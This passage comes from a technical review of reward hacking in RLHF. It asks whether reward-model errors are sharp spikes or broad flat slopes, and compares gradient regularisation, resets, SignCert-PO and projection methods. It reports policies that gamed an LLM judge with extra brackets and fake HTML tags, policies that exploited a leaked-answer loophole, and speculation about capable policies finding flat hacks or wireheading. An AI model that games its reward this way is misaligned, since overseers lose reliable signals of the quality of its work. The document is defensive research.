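A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that this is at least 2(p − q)². With σ for the logistic function, a sharp pair has p between σ(−Lδ) and σ(Lδ), while q is either above σ(K) or below σ(−K). The two probabilities therefore differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ). Pairs that are not sharp can't have a negative excess loss, so averaging over all pairs gives

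excess loss ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P(sharp pair)

Suppose K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% of pairs are sharp. Then σ(2) = 0.881 and σ(0.5) = 0.622, a difference of 0.258. Twice the square of this difference is 0.133, which is the minimum excess loss for each sharp pair, so the average excess loss over all pairs is at least 0.013. The KL formula gives a higher minimum of 0.219 for each sharp pair, or 0.022 averaged over all pairs. For comparison, a model that always predicted 50% would have a total loss of 0.693 per pair.

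The 10% figure may be too high, because a sharp pair requires the policy to independently sample two nearly identical outputs. Two long answers to the same prompt will rarely be that similar unless the policy has become very repetitive. If only 1% of pairs are that close, the bound can't exceed 0.0013 with these values, even if all of them are sharp.

### What flatness does not establish

Together, the two propositions don't guarantee that the reward model is accurate. One shows that flatness limits the number of sharp pairs, and the other gives a lower bound on the error that sharp pairs cause. Without sharp pairs, that bound reduces to the excess loss being at least zero, which is always true.

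A reward model that reversed true preference would be exactly as smooth as true preference. If a pair's true difference is 1.5, people prefer the better output 82% of the time, but the reversed model would predict 18%, for an excess loss of 0.95. It would make the same kind of mistake on every pair with a real difference, yet none of the pairs would be sharp. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether their method avoids flat but incorrect regions. They also weakened the title of their first version, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026), by replacing "Prevents" with "Mitigates" in the ICML version.

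Flatness would improve accuracy much only if sharp pairs accounted for a large part of the reward model's errors. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts that reward hacking is generally more brittle than other strategies. Whether a strategy counts as hacking depends on what people wanted, and nothing in the policy or the reward function shows which strategies are hacks. The discussion also suggests testing this directly by comparing how the reward varies around hacked solutions and around other solutions. Policies with similar reward scores but different gold scores would suit this test well.

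### Distances between answers

Language models don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. They generate words from a fixed list, so there is no mean answer to add Gaussian noise to. The propositions also require a distance between answers, and the result depends on which distance one chooses.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance between answers in a representation that captures meaning, such as the language model's internal activations, since the number of changed words is a poor guide to meaning. A wrong answer with unusual formatting would then be close to the same wrong answer with ordinary formatting. If a reward model scored only the unusually formatted one highly, the reward would be sharp between them, and that sharpness would reflect a real error.

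The distance has to meet two requirements, though. Answers that are close must be about equally good, or true preference won't be Lipschitz continuous with a useful constant. Small changes to the policy's parameters must also move its answers only a small distance, or flatness in the parameters won't be evidence about nearby answers. Nobody has shown that distance between a language model's activations meets both requirements.

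Mathematics is especially hard to reconcile with the continuity assumption. If a problem has only one correct final answer, true reward jumps between that answer and all others, however similar the reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues concede that this could violate their assumption. Some of their results still come from mathematics problems, so the theory can't fully explain why the method worked there.

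### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the theory without an explicit penalty on the gradient norm. They used reference resets, which replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy every R steps. Each reset drops the penalty to zero, and the policy can then move away from its new reference.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends resets for a different reason. As training goes on, the KL term can dominate the loss, so the policy hardly changes. Resetting the reference policy and the optimiser together lets the policy keep improving.

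Earlier research had found that ordinary gradient descent behaves as if it had a weak penalty on the gradient norm, because its steps have finite size. Ackermann and colleagues observed that, within each period, the gradient norm fell substantially only after the reward had stopped rising. They therefore kept training past that point, usually for 200 steps per period, so that the policy could reach a flatter region before the next reset.

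They have an argument against the simpler explanation that resets just weaken the penalty. Let λ be the strength of the KL penalty. If training reaches the best possible policy in each period, the policy after k periods is

π_k ∝ π_start × exp(k × score/λ)

which is also the best policy under a single penalty of strength λ/k. Five periods with λ = 0.3 should therefore lead to the same policy as one long run with λ = 0.06. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these settings, the reward model's scores were roughly similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Gradually weakening the penalty towards the original model didn't match resets either. The route that training takes evidently matters, though these comparisons don't show that flatness is the reason.

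Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why resets help even when the reward has no error. They study how many samples a policy needs, on average, to produce a best possible answer. In an example they constructed, the starting model needs at most six. Standard training with a fixed reference raises the average reward but makes the best answer exponentially rare, so learning stalls. Resets allow a stronger penalty in each period, which keeps the best answers likely enough for the policy to sample.

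This theory has only one reward, so it doesn't readily explain why two policies with similar reward scores would have different gold scores. It does make a small gradient weaker evidence of a good optimum, because in Huang and colleagues' example the gradient nearly vanishes while the policy is still far from the best one.

### The summarisation run

The most direct evidence for the theory comes from a run in which Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries, and the reward model used in training learned from those labels. The run used reference resets, and the researchers tracked three quantities:

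- the gradient norm of the average score
- policy sharpness, measured as the largest fall in average score among 32 random changes to the policy's parameters
- the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of the policy's current summaries, with the gold model choosing the better one

Just after each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, all three quantities fell together. The next period began with a reward model more accurate on the policy's outputs.

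This pattern is more informative than the correlation Kim and Sim report because it recurred in every period, so one steady trend can't explain it. It also fits poorly with the idea that error depends only on distance from the starting model, because then the loss should fall late in a period only if the policy moved back towards that model.

However, after each reset the policy changed quickly and then settled down, and many quantities could follow that cycle. The gradient norm depends partly on how evenly the policy spreads probability across answers. If a policy chooses between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, its gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between their scores. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 25, although neither answer nor its score has changed. A falling gradient norm may therefore show that the policy has come to favor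 one answer strongly, rather than that it has reached a flatter part of the reward surface.

The loss is ambiguous too, because the theory concerns excess loss, while the experiment measured total loss, which also depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. Summaries that differ more clearly in quality would lower the loss even if the reward model were no better at judging close cases.

A further experiment on the same task varied the strength of gradient regularisation for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters. Stronger regularisation lowered the Bradley-Terry loss on 4,096 pairs labelled by the gold model. With strong regularisation, the loss fell below its initial value, which did not happen with a KL penalty or with resets. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment controlled the regularisation. But the reward model stayed the same, so the improvement must come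 from the pairs the policy produced. Those pairs might lack sharp errors, as the theory predicts, or they might simply be easier.

The variety of the policy's outputs could also matter. *Flat-RLVR* reports that SAM made a language model's correct answers to mathematics problems more diverse. An automatic checker supplied the reward, so the added diversity did not depend on avoiding a reward model's mistakes. If gradient regularisation also makes summaries more varied, it could leave fewer near-identical pairs and widen the differences in quality, both of which could lower the loss.

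Ackermann and colleagues also trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge. Without regularisation, the policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, while its true accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm rose as this hacking began, but it had also spiked in the summarisation run whenever the reward was rising quickly. When a policy starts to use any strategy that earns more reward, only some of its sampled answers use it, so their scores differ widely and the gradient grows. This would happen whether the strategy was a trick with brackets or a better way to solve the problem.

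## The case that steepness carries the preference signal

A policy learns from differences in score. If a reward model gave every output the same score, its surface would be flat and the policy would learn nothing. Razin and colleagues presented a theorem at NeurIPS 2025 that extends this to nearly flat surfaces. Ono and colleagues give an output more influence on training when its score differs sharply from its group's average.

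### Reward variance and training speed

Reward variance measures how much a reward model's scores differ among the current policy's outputs for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled outputs. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a policy produces four answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, from worst to best, and another scores them 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the reward variance is 0.000125 for the first and 0.0125 for the second.

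Razin and colleagues proved that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts at the start of training. The bound holds for true preference as well as for the reward model's score. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 100, so the minimum time is about 4.6 times longer with the first reward model. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could still grow quickly once training began. The new proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

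Multiplying the first model's scores by ten would give them the same spread as the second's. Razin and colleagues argue that this would also multiply the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and it didn't change their findings in preliminary experiments. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, rescales automatically by dividing each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With exact scores, the two reward models in the example would then have identical effects. The theorem doesn't cover this division, but Razin and colleagues report that the theorem's implications hold in experiments with GRPO.

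High variance doesn't require a sharp surface. In the toy drawing, a policy that produces x = 1, 2 and 3 equally often gets scores of 1, 3 and 5 from the broad hill, for a variance of 2.7. A policy that produces only 6, 6.5 and 7 gets zero each time and learns nothing, even though a spike 25 times as steep as the hill stands nearby. Flatness does limit the variance, however. If the score is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, then

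reward variance ≤ ½ × L² × average squared distance between two outputs

Flattening the whole surface would therefore eventually deprive the policy of its signal, but removing one narrow spike might cost it almost nothing.

### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. The first ranks every answer correctly but keeps all the scores within a tiny range, which can make training arbitrarily slow. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good answer much higher than the rest. Training with the second model raises true preference by the chosen amount in a time at most proportional to one over that answer's starting probability.

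The second reward model is almost completely inaccurate only if every pair counts equally. Its one large difference in score favours a good answer. The theorem therefore shows that a few large differences are enough if they favour good answers, but it does not show that large differences usually do.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. One reward model might give a high score to only the first of two good answers, and another to only the second. A policy that almost never produces the first answer gets nearly constant scores from the first model and learns much faster from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that almost never produces the second answer. The proofs of both theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer, whereas a language model's parameters each affect many answers.

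None of this matters for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a similar difference between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. But it predicted reinforcement learning results poorly in tests with 17 reward models. Those results were much the same for benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, and dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. That drop fits the third theorem, although a mismatch between base models could do harm in other ways too.

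### Separating variance from accuracy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models. A gold reward model called ArmoRM supplied the preferences. Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth kept the gold model's ranking but compressed its scores. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale, so low variance means a model's scores for this policy's answers cover little of its range.

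| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

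After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the rise in the score used for training and 0.834 with the rise in the gold score. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.283 with the rise in the gold score. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the rise in the gold score, at 0.940.

These correlations come from only six reward models. Among the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers have a correlation of 0.999, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The evidence that variance matters comes from the sixth, which was perfectly accurate but raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. Similarly, for the first couple of passes, training directly on the gold score raised it less than training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance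 did.

That early lead didn't last in longer runs, where the gold score levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold score with less movement away from the starting policy.

Another experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. Of the four models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, so its high variance made the policy learn its mistakes faster and did not improve the gold score.

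*MMR1* (2025), on training models that reason about images and text, proves a complementary result for a basic training algorithm, where the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the reward variance. Improvement is measured by the reward used in training, so this result doesn't account for errors in that reward either. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that their vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more to the final policy than their scores on the original RewardBench. Training with the smallest reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while answer lengths were much more stable with the largest.

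### How easily an advantage changes sign

An answer's advantage is its score minus its group's average. Ono and colleagues weight answers using how much the reward model's final layer must change to reverse the advantage's sign. A short calculation gives this amount.

In most reward models, the earlier layers turn an answer into a list of numbers h, its features, and the final layer computes the score

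r = w · h + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Write h_mean for the average features of the group. The constant cancels when the group average is subtracted, so the advantage of answer j is

A_j = w · (h_j − h_mean)

Now change the weights by a small list of numbers δ. The advantage changes by δ · (h_j − h_mean). For a δ of given length, this change is largest when δ points along the answer's deviation from the group or directly against it, and its size is then ‖δ‖ × ‖h_j − h_mean‖. The sign can flip once this reaches |A_j|, so the smallest change that can flip it has length

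radius_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h_mean‖

The radius is also the slope of the score between the group average and the answer, since the score changes by |A_j| over a distance of ‖h_j − h_mean‖. An answer therefore has a large radius if its score rises or falls steeply along the direction in which it differs from its group.

Let w = (3, 4), and take two answers with deviations of (0.6, 0.8) and (4, −2.5).

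| Deviation | Advantage | Distance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, −2.5) | 3 × 4 − 4 × 2.5 = 2 | 4.72 | 0.42 |

The first deviation points in the same direction as w, so its radius equals the length of w, the largest possible value. The second is almost at right angles to w, so changing the weights from (3, 4) to about (2.64, 4.22) would reduce its advantage to zero.

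SignCert-PO, the training method that Ono and colleagues built on this, multiplies each advantage by

1 − ε / radius_j

With ε = 1, the first advantage falls from 5 to 4 and the second from 2 to −2.7, so training now discourages an answer that the reward model scored above average. The method makes such reversals common by setting ε so that a fixed share of the answers in each batch has a radius below it. In the main experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a share of 40% worked best.

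Uncertainty about the sign of an answer's advantage would justify ignoring the answer, but it is harder to see why it would justify reversing the update. The reversal comes from assuming the worst final layer within the allowed distance, separately for each answer. Ono and colleagues also work out a probabilistic version, in which averaging the advantage over plausible final layers leaves it unchanged.

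### Does a large radius mean a correct sign?

The experiments compared SignCert-PO with Dr.GRPO, which uses the unmodified advantages, and with three other defences against reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a gold model preferred the policy's output to a reference answer. The first four rows are for summarising Reddit posts, and the last two for following general instructions.

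| Policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Best of the other defences | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, though several margins are small. In the other setting, it clearly lost to BSPO, a method that discourages outputs unlike those the policy produced before training. The 39-point gain over Dr.GRPO for Pythia 1B comes mostly from Dr.GRPO's collapse late in training. At its best, Dr.GRPO reached a win rate of 55.8%, against 62.1% for SignCert-PO. A judge from an unrelated model family, Gemma 3, gave lower win rates for Pythia 1B but ranked the methods in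 the same order.

Ono and colleagues also checked the radius directly against the gold model. They sampled eight summaries for each of 500 posts, sorted the summaries into ten groups by radius, and compared the signs of their advantages under the reward model and the gold model. The signs matched more often for summaries with larger radii, so the radius helps predict the reward model's errors. Two further tests measured only how stable the signs were. The radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a sign survived random changes to all the reward model's parameters, and 0.67 with how often it survived noise in the numbers that represent the input words.

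Much of the benefit doesn't depend on slope, though. Another version of the method ignores distance in feature space and weights answers only by the size of their advantage. For Pythia 1B, it won 54.3% of comparisons, achieving 33 of the 39 points that SignCert-PO gained over Dr.GRPO. In SignCert-PO itself, low-weight answers differed from the rest mainly in having small advantages. The results are therefore stronger evidence for relying on large score differences than for relying on steep ones.

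Keeping the reward model accurate didn't always improve the policy either. In one test, run with a single random seed, the researchers trained the reward model on 2.3 million pairs, enough for it to overfit. The reward model's average accuracy on the policy's outputs was higher with the 40% setting than under Dr.GRPO (69.2% vs. 59.8%), but the policy's win rate was lower (43.0% vs. 64.1%).

### Whether the two views conflict

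SignCert-PO gives most weight to steep differences and reduces or reverses the weight of shallow ones, while Kim and Sim treat steepness as a warning. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because they measure steepness over different distances. S1 measures how much the score drops after a tiny change to a picture's pixels in the worst direction. The radius measures the slope in feature space between an answer and the average of its group, which may be far from the answer.

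S1 would be useless if measured in the final layer's feature space, because the gradient there is w everywhere. A step of length 0.01 in the worst direction lowers the score by 0.05 for both answers in the example. Their radii differ only because their deviations point in different directions. Any variation in S1 between pictures must come from the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features.

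A good picture could pass both tests, because small pixel changes would hardly move its features and it would still score well above the other pictures in its group. The two measures conflict when an invisible change to the pixels moves the features a long way in the direction of w. Suppose such a change shifts a picture's features by (0.6, 0.8) from those of its group. Its score rises by 5 and its radius is 5, so SignCert-PO gives it the highest possible weight, although S1 would flag it as sharp.

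The radius misses this error because it covers changes only to the final layer. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the final-layer radius is never smaller than the radius for all the parameters, so it can overstate how safe a sign is. They too expect reward hacking to involve "sharp, non-robust computations", but they mean sharpness over the reward model's parameters.

Their test with input noise comes closest to comparing the two measures. Answers with a large radius tended to keep their signs, which suggests that the measures may often agree for text. But random noise is much milder than the worst-case change in S1, and a large advantage would keep its sign under more noise even on an equally steep surface.

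### When true preference is steep

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reward model's surface is too flat. One answer correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false, and a third adds a clause to the false version. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, respectively.

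By the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores predict that people would choose the true answer over its one-word variant 50.2% of the time, and over the longer false answer 45.5% of the time. If informed people chose the true answer over the variant 95% of the time, the correct score difference between the two would be 2.9, almost 300 times the difference the reward model gives. Low sharpness would then be a sign of error, and a better reward model would have a steeper surface here.

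A small change to a picture can also sharply change how much people like it. A sixth finger 20 pixels wide and 80 long covers only 0.6% of a 512-by-512-pixel picture, but it can ruin the picture. Kim and Sim's hypothesis is consistent with this example if S1 considers only changes too small to see. Text has no such invisible changes, apart from oddities such as extra spaces.

The usual reply, which Ackermann and colleagues also give, is to measure distance by meaning. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" in an answer about Schrödinger's cat is then a large change, so a large difference in score no longer counts as sharp.

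*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts part of this idea into practice by training a reward model to list the differences between two answers before choosing one. The model labels a difference as material if it affects the facts, the reasoning or an explicit instruction, and treats length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. Training rewards the model only for a correct choice, and rewards it more if its list matches a reference list of the differences that matter. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 76.1% accuracy on RM-Bench overall and 73.1% on the chat questions, where the wrong answers contain inserted factual errors.

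The Ties part of *RewardBench 2* tests whether scores are flat and steep in the right places. Each prompt has several equally correct answers, as in "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model does well if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for violet and 0.5 for brown would meet this condition. The leading reward models in 2025 scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on Ties.

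However, neither approach supplies a distance. Both sort differences into those that should affect the score and those that should not, which already requires a judgement about preference. If "close in meaning" meant "equally good", every steep difference between close answers would be an error by definition, and the hypothesis would be untestable. A useful distance must be defined without using preferences, and it must depend on the prompt. Red and violet are interchangeable when someone asks for any colour of the rainbow, but not when they ask which colour has the longest wavelength.

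## The case that reward errors can be broad and flat

Some mistakes in a reward model, such as a steady preference for long answers, a favoured format or a glossy style, would survive any small change to an output. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from the opposite intuition, that reward hacking usually exploits something sharp. The main reason to doubt that intuition comes up in the discussion under the post.

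The post's author reasons that good writing depends on a complicated pattern of word choices, so using a few words more often shouldn't make a text much better. If such a change greatly raises the reward, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward model. Sharpness here means how steeply the average reward changes with the policy's word probabilities, not with its parameters, which affect those probabilities in complicated ways.

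### Penalising the most tempting word

At each position in a text, the method looks up the word that the policy considers most likely. It then estimates how much better that word would be than the one the policy sampled. Write g for this gain, in standard deviations, and p for the probability of the most likely word. The update multiplies the ordinary gradient by a and the gradient for the most likely word by b:

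a = (1 − p)(1 + g) + p(1 − g)^10

b = −(1 − p)g − p(1 − (1 − g)^10)

With g = 0, a is 1 and b is 0, so training proceeds as usual. With g = 0.5 and p = 0.2, a is 1.20 and b is −0.60. If p rises to 0.9, a falls to 0.15 and b to −0.95, so the update mostly pushes the policy away from its most probable word.

The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to continue the phrase "Of the existential philosophers,". The reward was a sentiment score that usually lay between −0.5 and 0.5, except that any text containing the word "Nietzsche" scored 1.0. The word appeared in 26% of texts from the 50 policies trained with the new method and in 85% of texts from the 50 trained without it. Sentiment scores without the bonus did not differ significantly between the two groups. However, the policies trained with the new method also began to earn rewards above 0.5 near the end of training,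 so the method may only have slowed the hack.

One commenter objected that the test suited the method too well, since the flaw was a single word and the method penalises one word at a time. They wanted a test with a gold reward model, like those of Gao and colleagues. The method also doesn't distinguish a flaw from a word that deserves its advantage, such as the correct digit in a sum.

The bonus is not much like a spike, either. If texts with the word score 1.0 and texts without it score 0.4 on average, a policy that uses the word in a fraction q of its texts gets an average reward of 0.4 + 0.6q, which is a straight line in q. Removing the word from a single text lowers its score a lot, but any other change leaves the score at 1.0.

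The author also looked for sharpness in the policy's parameters, using a reward that rose by 1.0 every time the word appeared. The author moved each trained policy's parameters along the direction in which the training objective curved most. Close to the trained parameters, the curvature was similar for policies that hacked the reward and policies that had no bonus to exploit. The hacking policies' peaks were steeper only when the author made larger changes or changed the last layer alone. This is a difficulty for gradient regularisation and SAM, which depend only on the objective near the current parameters. The author cautions that values of the objective aren't comparable between runs, which makes the difference in steepness harder to interpret.

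### Could a more capable policy find flat hacks?

A commenter explained the intuition with a mathematics exam. A tired student who does the work might score 60% instead of 80%, while a tired cheat gets caught and scores 0% instead of 100%, so cheating is the sharper policy. But a student who is much more capable than the teacher could make a mistake while cheating and still recover, so cheating would be much less sharp for that student.

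The author replied that an agent's intelligence does not affect where the reward function departs from the true objective. A more intelligent agent might find broad, flat hacks that a weaker one would miss, but those hacks would exist either way. The author took the objection as a rejection of the whole idea that hacks are sharp.

The commenter disagreed and gave the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier. A good landing scores 100, a crash scores −1,000, and ejecting safely over the sea scores 0. Suppose a pilot makes a dangerous slip in a fraction s of landings. If every slip causes a crash, the average score for attempting to land is 100 − 1,100s. If the pilot reacts fast enough to correct 99% of slips, the average is 100 − 11s. The score for each outcome hasn't changed, but the average is now 100 times less sensitive to slips.

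Whether a policy's ability affects flatness depends on which surface is measured. A fixed reward model gives an output the same score whoever produces it, so the policy's ability can't change the reward surface. But the policy's average score, as a function of its parameters, also depends on how the policy turns those parameters into outputs, and ability can flatten that surface. The objection is therefore more serious for Ackermann and colleagues, who penalise steepness in the policy's parameters, than for Kim and Sim, who measure steepness across pictures.

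The commenter added that a better search could find flat hacks even if 99% of hacks were sharp. If a policy came across 100 hacks independently, the chance that at least one was flat would be 63%. A penalty on sharpness would then favour that one. Another commenter predicted that strong regularisation would produce either an unintelligent but very robust policy or "wireheading with error-correction". Wireheading means taking control of the mechanism that delivers the reward. The author expected wireheading to be extremely sharp, because a plan that needs five exact actions fails if one is wrong, but error correction would remove that weakness.

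### Gentle slopes

Even common reward model errors can be broad and flat. Liu and colleagues write that reward hacking in text often produces repetitive, overly verbose or stylistically exaggerated answers. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every word, useful or not. Adding one word then raises the predicted chance that a person prefers the answer from 50% to 50.2%, while adding 200 words raises it to 88%.

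Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that a slope of this kind is enough to steer a policy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments), so each extra token lowered the reward by at most 0.08 points. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

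Lamparth and colleagues explain this as training pressure moving from one feature the reward model favours to another. If so, correcting one broad error can leave other errors for the policy to exploit. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers, even one that uses true preference, can always be used to determine whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it. Developers therefore have to examine the outputs of the policy trained on the corrected reward.

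### Flat but incorrect maxima

Ackermann and colleagues, whose theory covers only sharp pairs, warn that gradient regularisation may favour flat but incorrect maxima. If a reward had such maxima, they add, the method could even cause reward hacking, and monitoring the gradient norm could be misleading.

The toy drawing of a hill and a spike shows how this could happen. Suppose the spike is correct, the hill is an error, and the policy has a single parameter that sets x directly. With γ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.002 on the sides of the hill and 1.25 on the sides of the spike. A policy slightly off the top would therefore incur a larger penalty near the right answer than near the wrong one.

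Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this problem and knew of no reward with this characteristic. Their mathematics experiments provide some support for that, because correct answers were available and gradient regularisation improved accuracy. Their experiments on following general instructions provide weaker support, because GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial language model, both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final policies. If it rated some style more highly than people do, the evaluation would have counted that style as an improvement.

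### A loophole that flatness only delayed

In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues report a case in which both flatness methods eventually failed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 24,379 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. The set-up follows *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), which gives leaked answers as an example of such a loophole. Deng and colleagues measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

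With ordinary training, the training reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, as the policy learned to use the loophole. Gradient regularisation and SAM delayed this only a little. The table shows the true reward. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
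| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The methods reached similar peaks, so they differed mainly in how long the policy kept its ability to solve problems. After two epochs, the policies trained for flatness did no better than the one without protection.

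Deng and colleagues' projection method first trains the model for a few steps on clean data and records how its parameters change. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, splits this change into directions ordered by size. During reinforcement learning, the method keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along the largest directions, and gives more weight to the larger ones. For example, if the two largest directions have sizes 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A gradient with components of 4 and 2 along them, and 6 in some other direction, becomes 3, 0.5 and 0. The policy can hardly learn the loophole if it depends mostly on that other direction.

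A comparison of training runs motivated this design. Deng and colleagues measured how closely the main direction of parameter change at step 20 matched the direction at step 80, where 1 means perfect agreement. Average agreement was around 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run with reward hacking. In some layers of the hacking run, agreement was below 0.1. Hacking therefore coincided with a change in the direction of learning, which a penalty on steepness doesn't directly prevent.

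Projection had an advantage in the comparison because it used clean data that the flatness methods did not have. It also didn't always prevent the hack for good. With one direction, the policy had not fully adopted the loophole after 400 steps, but with five or ten, projection delayed the hack for only about 200 steps. Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and a stronger penalty on steepness might have delayed the hack longer. The reward was also not a learned preference model, so the experiment does not directly test whether such a model's errors are flat.

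Deng and colleagues did not measure the sharpness of the final policies, but this kind of hack is probably flat. Suppose solving a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right 98% of the time. It then solves 82% of problems. If a small parameter change lowers the rate per step to 96%, it solves only 66%. Copying a leaked answer takes one step, so the same change would lower the success rate of copying from 98% to 96%. Because cheating loses only 2 percentage points while the honest method loses about 15, a penalty on policy sharpness could favour cheating.

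### One recurring style

Reward hacks in image generators often produce the same look in picture after picture. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a generator that responded to a prompt for minimalism with an oily, over-rendered picture. A person scored the picture low, but the reward model scored it high. They call the general problem preference mode collapse, in which the generator settles on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures.

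To measure it, they wrote 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. They then trained FLUX, a widely used image generator, with rewards from HPS-v2.1, a version of the reward model that Kim and Sim used. The table compares the original generator with two versions trained by different reinforcement learning methods. Style coverage measures how much of the requested range of art styles appears in the pictures.

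| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | Style coverage | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.240 | 1.670 |
| After DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.241 | 1.664 |
| After Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.239 | 1.703 |

Flow-GRPO reduced style coverage by three-quarters, and variety in faces, layout and lighting also fell. PickScore and ImageReward barely reflected this collapse because each scores one picture at a time and can't detect that all the pictures look alike. Kim and Sim used these two models in place of human judges, so they could easily have missed this kind of hack.

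A correction developed by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the reward model's errors have a common source. HPS-v2.1 compares a numerical representation of the picture with one of the prompt. Chen and colleagues learned a single direction in the space of prompt representations and used it to adjust the score for every prompt. Training on the adjusted score raised the HPS-v2.1 score to 0.343 and brought style coverage to 0.253, which was higher than before training. If the errors were unrelated spikes, one adjustment would be unlikely to help with so many different prompts.

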